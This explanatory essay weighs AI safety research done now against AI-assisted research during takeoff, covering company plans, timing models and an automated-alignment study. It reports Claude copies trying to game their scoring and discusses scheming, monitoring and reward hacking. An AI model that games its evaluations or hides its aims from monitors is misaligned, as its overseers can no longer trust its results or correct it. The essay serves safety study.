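# Dividing AI safety effort between work done now and AI-assisted work during takeoff

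## What does it mean to leave safety work to AI systems?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including harm its developers didn't intend. Few people do this work. In 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models, perhaps 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that there were about six times as many by 2025. That is still a small fraction of all AI researchers.

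These several hundred people may soon get a lot of help from AI systems, which already write code, run experiments and plot results for safety researchers. If AI systems learn to do the whole job, a developer could run many copies of them around the clock. That makes it hard to know what to work on today. Someone who spends 2026 on a problem that AI systems could solve in a week in 2028 has perhaps wasted the year, but the loss is much greater if they leave the problem to AI systems that then arrive too late or give answers nobody can rely on. Systems able to do safety research can also do the research that makes AI more capable, so the help and the danger are likely to arrive together.

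### The terms

Transformer describes *alignment* as the challenge of getting an AI system to do what its user wants. Alignment concerns the system's motives, so an aligned system may still fail through incompetence, and it may faithfully serve a scammer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the approach of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, instead defines misalignment in terms of the developer's intent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual tasks.) Under this definition, a misaligned system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny.

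Safety work includes more than alignment research. In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith also includes the ability to judge how dangerous a given step in AI development is and to hold development back when it is too dangerous. He thinks AI systems could help with all of this, for example by securing software against attack, forecasting, or designing ways for rivals to verify that each is keeping an agreement.

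*AI labor* is research and other cognitive work that AI systems do. It varies in quantity, speed and quality, and it has a price. For *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a single alignment problem. The copies did a total of 800 hours of research over five days, at about $22 an hour.

*Automated AI R&D* is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems. For example, a model writes the training code for its successor, builds the environments in which the successor learns, and tests it. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of this work. Shah and colleagues find such a period plausible. Automated R&D would yield more AI systems and more efficient ones, which would automate still more R&D, leaving people very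 little calendar time to notice problems and react. Suppose AI researchers cut the time needed to build each generation of models from a year to two months. A safety team that takes four months to study one generation would then finish two generations late.

Carlsmith pictures this as a race between two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI drives further gains in capability. In the other, people use AI systems they can already run safely to get better at handling more capable ones. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. If AI speeds up capabilities research but not safety research, he expects disaster, at least if the alignment problem is fairly hard and nobody slows development down.

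*The window* is the period in which AI systems can do much of the safety research and people can still check or restrain them. For example, a model might be able to design and run a month's worth of experiments overnight but unable to get past the monitoring on the servers where it works. Carlsmith describes a similar idea, a "sweet spot" of capability in which AI systems could radically improve safety but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. Because the sweet spot is a range of capability rather than a period of time, AI systems could pass through even a wide one in a few weeks if progress is fast enough. Carlsmith does not assume that people will benefit from it, since the dangerous abilities might arrive as early as the useful ones, or people might fail to get good work out of systems capable of it.

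*Deferral* means leaving a problem unsolved now in the expectation that AI labor will solve it later. Shah and colleagues plan only for the capabilities that the next few steps of scaling could plausibly produce, and set aside the new risks that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would bring. This is close to deferral, but it strictly counts only if they expect AI systems to address those risks, and they do not commit to a view on who will.

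*Handoff* means giving AI systems responsibility for safety research and decisions, with people no longer checking most of the work. For example, a company would have handed off if its models decided that their successor was safe to train, based on evidence no employee had read. In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes handoff from an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a phrase he borrows from the researcher Jan Leike. An alignment MVP is AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People could still supervise such an AI. They could let it do the research on its own, for instance, while reading the output as it appeared and stepping in only when they found something wrong.

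The last term is *groundwork*, the work that people do now to make later AI labor on safety more productive or easier to check. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It could do so because researchers had already built benchmarks to measure each failure. Anthropic has since done more groundwork by releasing the software in which its agents worked, so that others can build on it.

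### Doing, preparing, deferring

A safety team can work on deception now, for example, by devising a training method that makes current models less deceptive and testing whether it holds up. It can instead prepare the problem for AI systems by deciding what counts as deception, writing tests that a clever agent cannot game, and collecting examples of good and bad research on the subject. Or it can defer the problem and spend the year on something else.

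Preparing and deferring are easy to confuse because in both cases AI systems produce the eventual answer. But preparation takes human time now, sometimes more than a first attempt at the problem would, while deferral frees that time. A plan to "let the AIs do it" is deferral if it includes no preparation.

Deferral and handoff are also separate decisions, one about when the work happens and the other about who checks it. A team could postpone work on deception until 2028 and then review every line the AI systems produce, while another could hand a problem to AI systems tomorrow and never look at the results.

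### From OpenAI's 2022 plan to the end of Superalignment

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, brought the idea of building AI to do alignment research into a major company's published plans. The plan had three parts. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, where people rate a model's outputs and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. It would train models to help people rate outputs, since people cannot find every flaw in a large body of code or a scientific paper unaided. It would also train models to do alignment research themselves.

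Leike and his co-authors thought that a solution to alignment that works for AI of any capability was probably very hard to find. They proposed the more modest goal of building a system that makes faster and better progress on alignment than people can, which would then help find the rest of the solution. Their argument assumes that judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, so that people can move from writing research to reviewing it. It also assumes that a fairly narrow system, at human level only in the relevant fields, would be enough and would be easier to align than a general one.

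They acknowledged that the second premise could fail. The least capable models that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use without first being aligned, and then OpenAI would get little help from its own systems. Leike had raised another difficulty that March, in a post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*. Day to day, experimental alignment research looks much like any other machine learning research. By the time a system contributes significantly to alignment research, it may already be automating other machine learning research, and it could speed up AI in general more than it speeds up alignment. Nobody has resolved that worry since, and much of the disagreement about how to divide the work stems from it.

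In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. To align that first researcher, the team meant to develop a training method that works on tasks people struggle to judge, automatically search the resulting model for bad behavior and suspicious internal workings, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave the effort four years and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike put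 the deadline at mid-2027. He said the team would build the automated researcher and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence, which would leave the hardest problem to the AI.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever left the company and Leike resigned. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them, according to sources cited in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The sources also said that the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI described the change more mildly, telling Bloomberg that it was integrating the members more thoroughly into its research projects, according to Northeast Herald's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024).

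None of this is much evidence about whether the idea works, because the team broke up over people, priorities and resources long before it could have built what it was formed to build. It did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the same problem that Anthropic gave its nine copies of Claude in 2026. Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

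### What the companies plan now

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to give AI systems a larger role in their safety plans as the systems improve. The companies' documents support this, though how firmly the companies commit to it varies widely.

Anthropic goes furthest toward leaving safety work to AI systems. It says it automates alignment research so that safety can keep pace as AI begins to build itself, and that once Claude is better at this research than the best people, it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. It has already had a weaker Claude model try to correct an early version of a stronger one. This work is not yet a plan for handing safety over to AI. Nine copies of Claude tried to game their scoring even in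 a simple, closed setting, and Anthropic concluded that human oversight "remains essential".

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. One goal was to build an automated system that attacks Anthropic's own safeguards and finds more of substance than the outsiders it pays to attack them. Anthropic reports that it met this goal before the target date of January 1, 2027. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the roadmap's dates were chosen because Anthropic thinks automated R&D could arrive as soon as early 2027 and wants certain things in place by then.

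Google DeepMind is more guarded. Shah and colleagues want AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, because people will struggle to oversee anything much more capable than themselves. But they say only that AI "may" take on more safety research tasks if progress accelerates. Their approach does not primarily aim to build a system that can do safety research, although they think it could be adapted to do so. They also favor measures that developers can quickly apply to current training methods, since they find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030.

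OpenAI set out its version in 2022 and 2023, for a team that no longer exists. Cotra's remark suggests that the idea has lasted longer than the team, but she is an outsider summarizing public statements, and she doesn't give steps and dates, as the Superalignment announcement did.

### Who disagrees, and about what

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, makes the fullest case that AI labor will have to do most of the safety work and that people should prepare for it. Making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult research in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build the MVP first and finish the remaining work faster with its help. He argues that the MVP is also the better target if it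 turns out to be the only one people can build unaided, which it might. He thinks there is "a real shot" at this, which falls short of confidence, and he worries about ordinary failures, such as developers not putting in enough time, staff or computing power.

Leike is more optimistic. His post *Alignment is not solved* is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He does not think anyone is ready to align AI smarter than people, but Transformer quotes him as calling it "much easier" to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it.

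Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, also expects AI systems to do safety research, but he doesn't see that as a reason to relax now. He thinks the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

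Others hold that people must make the decisive progress first. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that plans of this kind contain an "ordering error". They argue that AI systems must be aligned before people can use them safely and effectively, so an unaligned system cannot be used to solve alignment. Whether they are right depends on how well people can, by checking the work and limiting what the systems can do, get honest, useful research from systems whose motives they have not yet secured. Carlsmith believes people have a fair chance of doing this, and that it would be foolish to give up the most powerful tool available before making a serious attempt. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a version of the plan in which people must first confirm that the research agents are not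 *scheming*, meaning pursuing their own aims while hiding this from their overseers.

The third position is that none of this can work without slowing or stopping AI development. In early 2024, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held that humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment at all, for example by uploading minds to computers, and then let the enhanced people work on alignment. Carlsmith, who reports their view, notes that this would take a long time and so would probably need something like a sustained global pause.

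A much larger group wants the ability to slow down but doesn't claim that everything depends on it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that in 2026 some 1,337 people, including senior staff of all the major Western AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone could sign that request and still expect AI systems to do most of the safety research, and Carlsmith more or less holds both views. If the world can manage only a limited delay, he sees a case for using it inside the window, when each extra month adds a month of AI labor on safety, and a much weaker case for using it beforehand. But he acknowledges that developers who race ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment give everyone good reason to doubt that they will.

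## How much does future AI labor change the value of work done today?

The more AI labor someone expects in the window, the smaller a year of human research looks beside it. How much smaller depends on how the two kinds of labor combine, which is easiest to see in a model. The model's numbers are made up, because nobody knows how many AI systems will work on safety, how fast they will be or how long the window will last.

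### Counting researcher-years

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety for the two years before the window opens. They contribute 2,000 *researcher-years*, where a researcher-year is the work one human researcher does in a year. During the six-month window, developers run enough AI systems on safety research to match 10,000 people. This adds 5,000 researcher-years, for a total of 7,000.

Suppose also that the value of all this work grows with its logarithm, so that every doubling, such as from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 or from 2,000 to 4,000, adds the same value. This roughly accounts for the fact that researchers tend to take the easiest and most useful problems first. One more researcher-year is then worth 1 divided by the total. An extra researcher-year now is therefore worth 1/2,000 without AI labor and 1/7,000 with it, about 71% less.

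The loss depends heavily on the forecast. If the AI labor matches 100,000 people rather than 10,000, the loss rises from 71% to 96%. If it matches 10,000 but the window has only an even chance of opening, the expected loss is about 36%, because present work keeps its full value if no AI help arrives. Even the larger losses are not a reason to stop working. A researcher whose project has lost 71% of its value should switch only to a project that has lost less.

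### Many copies or fast copies

A count of researcher-years treats ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten. In research they usually aren't. Ten people who start on the same day will partly repeat one another's work, and none of them can build on a result that a colleague will only have next year. A better rule of thumb is:

progress = calendar time × speed × (number of workers)^0.5

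An ordinary human has a speed of 1. The exponent of 0.5 penalizes parallel work, so four times as many workers get only twice as much done. The last column of the table assumes that human and AI progress add together, and that value grows with the logarithm of the sum.

| Who does the work | Calendar time | Researcher-years | Progress | Loss in value of present work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 2 years | 2,000 | 63 | – |
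| 10,000 AI copies at human speed | 6 months | 5,000 | 50 | 44% |
| 1,000 AI copies at ten times human speed | 6 months | 5,000 | 158 | 71% |
| The same fast copies in a shorter window | 2 months | 1,667 | 53 | 45% |
| The same fast copies, with half their output discarded | 6 months | 5,000 | 79 | 56% |

The 10,000 slow copies and the 1,000 fast ones put in the same 5,000 researcher-years, but the fast ones make more than three times as much progress because each does five years of thinking in six months and can build on what it learns. The people also make more progress than the slow copies, with less than half as many researcher-years. A fast workforce loses most of its advantage if the window closes after two months. It loses half of its output if reviewers can't trust that half and have to throw it away.

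In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that if a developer doubles its research staff, the two halves may duplicate each other's work, and a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing. Copies of one AI model are especially prone to this because they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Human researchers also crowd together. According to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), ten thousand researchers who converge on one paradigm explore fewer than ten thousand directions. However, AI copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied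 in their thinking than human ones.

The exponent's value is a guess. The exponent comes from the standard economic model of innovation, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI without assuming that the exponent stays constant. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland, uses two values for a hypothetical future AI company with 4,000 researchers. Growth from 800 researchers to 4,000 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7, and growth from 4,000 to 200,000 to about 0.3, since the penalty gets worse as headcount rises. With an exponent of 0.7 in the model above, the 10,000 slow copies score 315 and the people score 252. With 0.3, the copies score 8 and the people 16. The fast copies score 2.5 times as much as the people whatever the exponent, because there are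 1,000 workers on each side.

Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that 200,000 AI copies, each as good as the best human researchers and 50 times as fast, would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as quickly as the ordinary company. On their numbers, the extra headcount accounts for only about a factor of three. Most of the gain comes from speed and quality, so a forecast of a million AI researchers is not very informative unless it includes their speed.

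Trammell thinks that even a falling exponent overstates the effect of adding workers, because it allows arbitrarily fast progress with enough of them. His example is a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds. At any given time, a field can use only so many researchers, and raising that limit takes better ways of dividing and recombining work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. He says hardly anyone has studied how high the limit is for AI research. One could find out by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and seeing at what group size extra agents mostly repeat work.

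### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is experiments that nobody can speed up. Suppose a project takes a person a year, with nine months of thinking, coding and writing and three months of waiting for training runs. An AI researcher working at ten times human speed finishes its own part in about four weeks but still waits three months. The project takes 3.9 months instead of 1.2, so the real speedup is about three. At that speed, the 1,000 fast copies score 49 rather than 158, which is less than the people scored. This estimate is too low for a researcher that can work on other projects while it waits, but not for a chain of experiments in which each one depends on the last. More computing power lets a developer run more such chains in parallel, but shortening any one of them takes an advance like faster chips. Cunningham and colleagues also list computing power for experiments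 as a possible bottleneck, and safety teams would compete for it with everyone else at the company.

The model also assumes that AI labor is at full strength from the day the window opens. In practice, people need time to fit new systems into their projects. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by Greenblatt, who imagines a year with AI systems that triple the rate of progress, then a year with systems that multiply it by ten. He thinks safety could lose half of the benefit because of slow integration, precautions and the particular difficulty of speeding up safety work, leaving about six additional years' worth of work. He calls this "quite optimistic". That is slightly more than the five years' worth that the model's 1,000 fast copies do, but it takes two calendar years instead of six months.

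AI may also speed up capabilities research before alignment research, as Leike warned in 2022. In one scenario in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030. Alignment research doesn't get a large speedup until 2032, because it depends on new conceptual insights and gives fewer clear signals of success. In that scenario, much of the 5,000 researcher-years might come too late to help, and work done now would keep most of its value.

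### Substitutes and complements

So far we have treated AI labor and human labor as *substitutes*, inputs that can replace each other, and added them together. They might instead be *complements*, where more of one makes the other more productive. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* illustrates the difference with a research group. In the additive case, people do some of the work, AI systems add more, and all that matters is whether the total is large enough. In the multiplicative case, people manage AI graduate students, and progress is limited by how well they can direct and judge the students' work. In that case, the understanding people build now makes all later AI labor more useful.

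If value grows with the logarithm of human work *times* AI work, the 71% loss disappears. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, an extra researcher-year now is worth 1/2,000 however much AI labor follows. If value grows with the product itself, every AI system that developers add makes present work more valuable.

One commenter on the post doubted that knowing a subject well enough to supervise AI work on it would stay the bottleneck for long. The commenter argued that people who want AI systems to solve their favorite problem would do better to work on ways of overseeing those systems. Better oversight would let people safely use more powerful systems, which would help with everyone's favorite problem. The reply was that nobody can yet determine scientifically whether a given system is safe enough to use, and that finding out takes the basic research the commenter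 wanted to postpone. Both sides treat human work as a complement to AI labor, but they disagree about which kind of human work is needed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a formal model of AI research in general, in which AI labor can either complement human work or substitute for it. The model splits research into tasks that AI can perform and tasks that only people can. As AI improves, each unit of computing power yields more research on the first group, and the second group shrinks. If the human-only tasks take up a tenth of the time and every task has to get done, no amount of AI labor can make research more than ten times as fast, and anyone who can do the remaining tasks is extremely valuable. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people might remain necessary because of AI's "lack of taste", meaning poor judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing.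 But if the human-only share shrinks to nothing, AI systems become substitutes for people and greatly outnumber them. AI labor could easily start out as a complement to human work and end up as a substitute, perhaps within the same window.

### The case for groundwork

Groundwork is worth doing because it complements later AI labor. A team of 20 people with a year to spare could add 20 researcher-years of direct research. Suppose they instead build something, such as a good set of tests, that makes the 5,000 researcher-years of AI labor in the window 1% more productive. That adds the equivalent of 50 researcher-years, two and a half times as much. The team breaks even at a 0.4% improvement. If there are 50,000 researcher-years of AI labor, a 1% improvement is worth 25 times the direct work. The parallel penalty strengthens the case for groundwork, because 20 extra people doing direct research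 in a field of 1,000 add only about half as much progress per head as the average researcher there.

Groundwork helps only if the window opens, whereas direct research matters most if it doesn't. Under the same logarithmic assumption, an extra researcher-year is worth 3.5 times as much in a world without AI labor. The 1% improvement then beats direct research only if the chance of a useful window is above 70%. For a 2% improvement, the threshold falls to about 47%. Groundwork can therefore be the better choice, but building tests that no AI system ever uses improves the window by 0%. Nobody has measured how large the improvement would be in practice.

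### Ord's essay on timing

People were asking when to do this kind of work long before any company planned an automated alignment researcher. In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord published *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, about work against threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, only to learn that AI was not the main danger, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Ord found it plausible that specific research at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research later.

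Other kinds of work are better done early. *Course-setting* means finding out that a movement is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which saves more the sooner it happens. *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organization. *Growth* means using labor now to get more labor later, for instance by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work. He guessed that growth and course-setting together might make acting early worth ten times as much. He also mentioned *serial depth*, the number of stages that have to follow one another, just as each story of a skyscraper must be finished before the next is started. He was least sure about this factor because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

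Ord thought some direct research has to come early to show that a risk is credible, to win academic respect or to keep a movement going. But he valued this early work more for those effects than for its results.

Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave median dates of 2040 or 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which was then 25 to 35 years away. A team preparing in 2026 for a window in 2028 knows far more about what it is preparing for. The systems it works with may closely resemble the ones that will exist then, so the one-tenth guess seems too harsh for that case. But AI labor gives another reason to wait. Ord noted that later researchers might do the same work more easily with tools built in the meantime, and an AI system that does the research itself is an extreme example of such a tool. The prospect that even well-chosen work will soon take little effort is now at least as great a concern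 as the main worry in 2014, that early work would be aimed at the wrong problems.

The date is still very uncertain, though. In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He wants people to hedge against an early arrival, but also wants some of them to found fields, train students and do basic research that becomes useful only after many years. On a distribution like his, a field that relies entirely on AI-assisted work starting in 2028 could still be waiting for it in 2035, having accomplished little.

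Of the reasons to do safety work now, growing the field is the one that AI labor weakens most. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a developer with artificial researchers could run about 20 times as many of them within weeks, or within hours if it took computing power from other uses. A student who needs three years of training may add one researcher to a field that has just gained thousands. But this applies only to work the artificial researchers can do. People who can tell good AI research from bad, or who can persuade a company to give safety its share of the computing power, would take as long to recruit as they do now.

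The value of self-improvement similarly depends on what is learned. Skill at writing experiment code is losing value, while skill at directing AI systems may be gaining it. A commenter on the additive and multiplicative models reports that language models help them only with questions they can almost answer already, because otherwise they can't spot a convincing wrong answer. This is one person's experience, and better language models could make such knowledge more or less important. If the pattern holds up, a year spent learning a subject properly is partly groundwork for working with AI later.

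Course-setting is a stronger reason to work early than it was in 2014. If the 5,000 researcher-years in the model go to the wrong problem, the wasted labor is two and a half times all the work people did in the two years before. AI systems might eventually choose directions better than people do, but people would then have to decide whether to believe them. How much serial depth favors early work depends mostly on the type of chain, because fast AI systems can greatly shorten a chain of arguments but barely shorten a chain of slow training runs.

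### Byrnes on "endgame safety"

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defines "endgame safety" in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* as the safety work that people couldn't or didn't do in advance and must do in the last moments before, or even after, dangerous AI exists. Some of this work can't be done earlier. For example, people can't check each line of an AGI's source code for bugs until the code exists. Byrnes accepts that endgame safety work is important and unavoidable, but he objects to two conclusions that others draw from this.

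One of them is that people should bring the endgame forward so that they can get started on it. Byrnes answers that the endgame will come anyway, and that bringing it forward by some years is like having all the safety researchers hibernate for that long. They lose the work they would have done and gain nothing in return. A commenter protested that hardly anyone believes this crude version, and Byrnes discusses a more careful one, in which an earlier endgame goes better because less unused computing power has piled up, making takeoff slower. He distrusts it because it requires guessing which bottlenecks will appear and in which order, for both safety and capabilities.

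Another commenter on the post made a better argument for hurrying, which depends on AI labor. If only three developers have the best models and one of them cares mostly about safety, perhaps a third of all automated research will go to safety. If there are eight such developers two years later, the share might be only an eighth. With those shares in the model above, if the window opens now, safety gets 158 from the fast copies and nothing from the two years of human work. If it opens in two years, safety gets 63 from people plus three-eighths of 158, or 122 in total. Hurrying is therefore better for safety in this example, and would be whenever two years of waiting cut safety's share by more than about 40%.

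That win is fragile because it assumes that the hurried window lasts just as long, and that people with two years' less practice at checking AI systems can get equally reliable work out of them. If either assumption is wrong and this cuts the hurried window's output by a quarter, waiting is better again. The commenter acknowledged that the argument depended on quite a few assumptions.

Byrnes also rejects the conclusion that researchers in the endgame will know so much more that resources should move from present work to theirs. He agrees that they will know more, but expects them to have very little time, because if they don't deploy their system soon, someone less careful probably will. Hiring ten times as many people won't get ten times as much done, and new people need training. He thinks conceptual research is especially likely to need years of calendar time, because no experiment settles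 its results and they must be judged by argument. He thinks the same of persuading a field to accept a counterintuitive idea. And if the whole approach to AGI turns out to be wrong, nobody will have time to start again.

AI labor weakens this argument somewhat. Byrnes is thinking of human hires, who need training, while a new copy of an AI researcher doesn't. If AI systems can do good conceptual research at ten times human speed, five years of it would take six months. But they can't make the stubborn people in a field change their minds ten times as fast, and their speed doesn't make a company reconsider design choices it made two years earlier. Byrnes concludes that some safety work belongs now and some belongs in the endgame, and that people should plan for both. That conclusion still holds with AI labor, though which work belongs in each period changes.

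### Will AI systems make present work obsolete?

None of this shows that a particular project is worth doing. A skeptic can agree with Byrnes that people shouldn't sit idle and still hold that AI systems will soon redo most of today's research, better, in an afternoon. The model may even overstate the value of present work. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine 200,000 AI copies running at 50 times human speed. If just 1% of them worked on safety for six months, their progress would come to about 1,120, compared with 63 for people, and present work that AI systems could do instead would lose 95% of its value.

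For direct research of that kind, the skeptic is mostly right. At most, an obsolete result saves the labor of redoing it, which isn't much. A project that takes ten people a year saves the AI systems in the original model ten researcher-years out of 5,000. It saves nothing if it answers a question about today's AI models that doesn't matter for later ones.

The sensible response is often to reorder projects. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* advises putting off engineering-heavy projects until AI agents can carry out a detailed plan, except for big projects that speed up other people's work, such as ControlArena, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. It suggests that finishing ten small projects in six months and then a big one in two months is often better than spending seven months on the big one alone. Reordering works only if the agents arrive roughly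 when expected.

Unfinished research can also keep some value by guiding what AI systems study. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could prompt a capable AI system to continue even a very incomplete research agenda. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the system's own judgment about what to study. A commenter on that post replied that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of perhaps ten. The commenter is probably right that there is some discount, though nobody has a way to measure it. If an AI system needs only the outline of an agenda, a researcher should write the outline this year and leave the last four-fifths of the work undone.

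The obsolescence argument is weakest for work that people need before they can use AI labor at all. An AI system can't make a result obsolete if people won't run the system without that result. For example, a team working out how to catch a research agent that falsifies its results should not wait, because people will need the answer as soon as they start using research agents. By contrast, a team with a year of routine engineering ahead of it should probably write a careful plan and wait.

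## How much safety research can AI systems do now?

Whether a safety team should wait for AI agents depends on how much of its work agents can already do. The most direct test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 study mentioned earlier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents the narrow task of finding a training method that reduces a known fault in a small model while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact. The agents succeeded for all ten faults tested. The same Claude model did much worse when other researchers gave it open questions with no score attached.

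### Ten failures with a score

Each run began with four agents that surveyed the published work on one failure. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel. Each agent read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searched the web, and ranked a few candidate methods. It wrote up its favorite as a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. A separate copy of Claude checked the agent's code. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU (the kind of chip that developers use to train AI). A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could read it and reuse the code. The agent then started again, with only a file of notes as its memory of the last attempt. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours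 and typically produced 150 to 200 methods per failure.

The rules barred agents from training the small model on a stronger model's output or on material from the benchmarks used to score it.

Chen and colleagues measured success as "safety headroom closed":

headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that scores 0.4 before training and 0.7 after has closed half of its headroom. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the headroom closed across them, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks gives 40%, while an ordinary average would give 57%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, the result is zero. A method was disqualified if it clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

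The table gives the headroom closed by the best method for each failure, as Chen and colleagues report it.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
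| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
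| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents were trying to raise exactly these scores, so Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models had improved on anything else. For each failure, they held back one benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The gains also carried over when they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had only about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Finally, they audited the models with Petri, a tool that simulates situations designed to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation, and the trained models behaved better on almost every failure. The Petri audit is the most convincing check because neither the agents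 nor the researchers had used Petri to choose the methods. Having several benchmarks per failure seems to have been essential, since the improvement did not generalize when agents optimized only one.

On Anthropic's site, the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The preprint's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is more accurate because people had already defined each of these failures and built tests for it. On the site, Chen and colleagues write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, but "objective" overstates it because language models grade some of the benchmarks. In the preprint, they claim only that the evaluations were specified in advance and did not rely on open-ended human judgment.

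### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose training methods. The participants proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents closed 67% of the headroom on jailbreaks and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 10% and 12% for the best human ideas.

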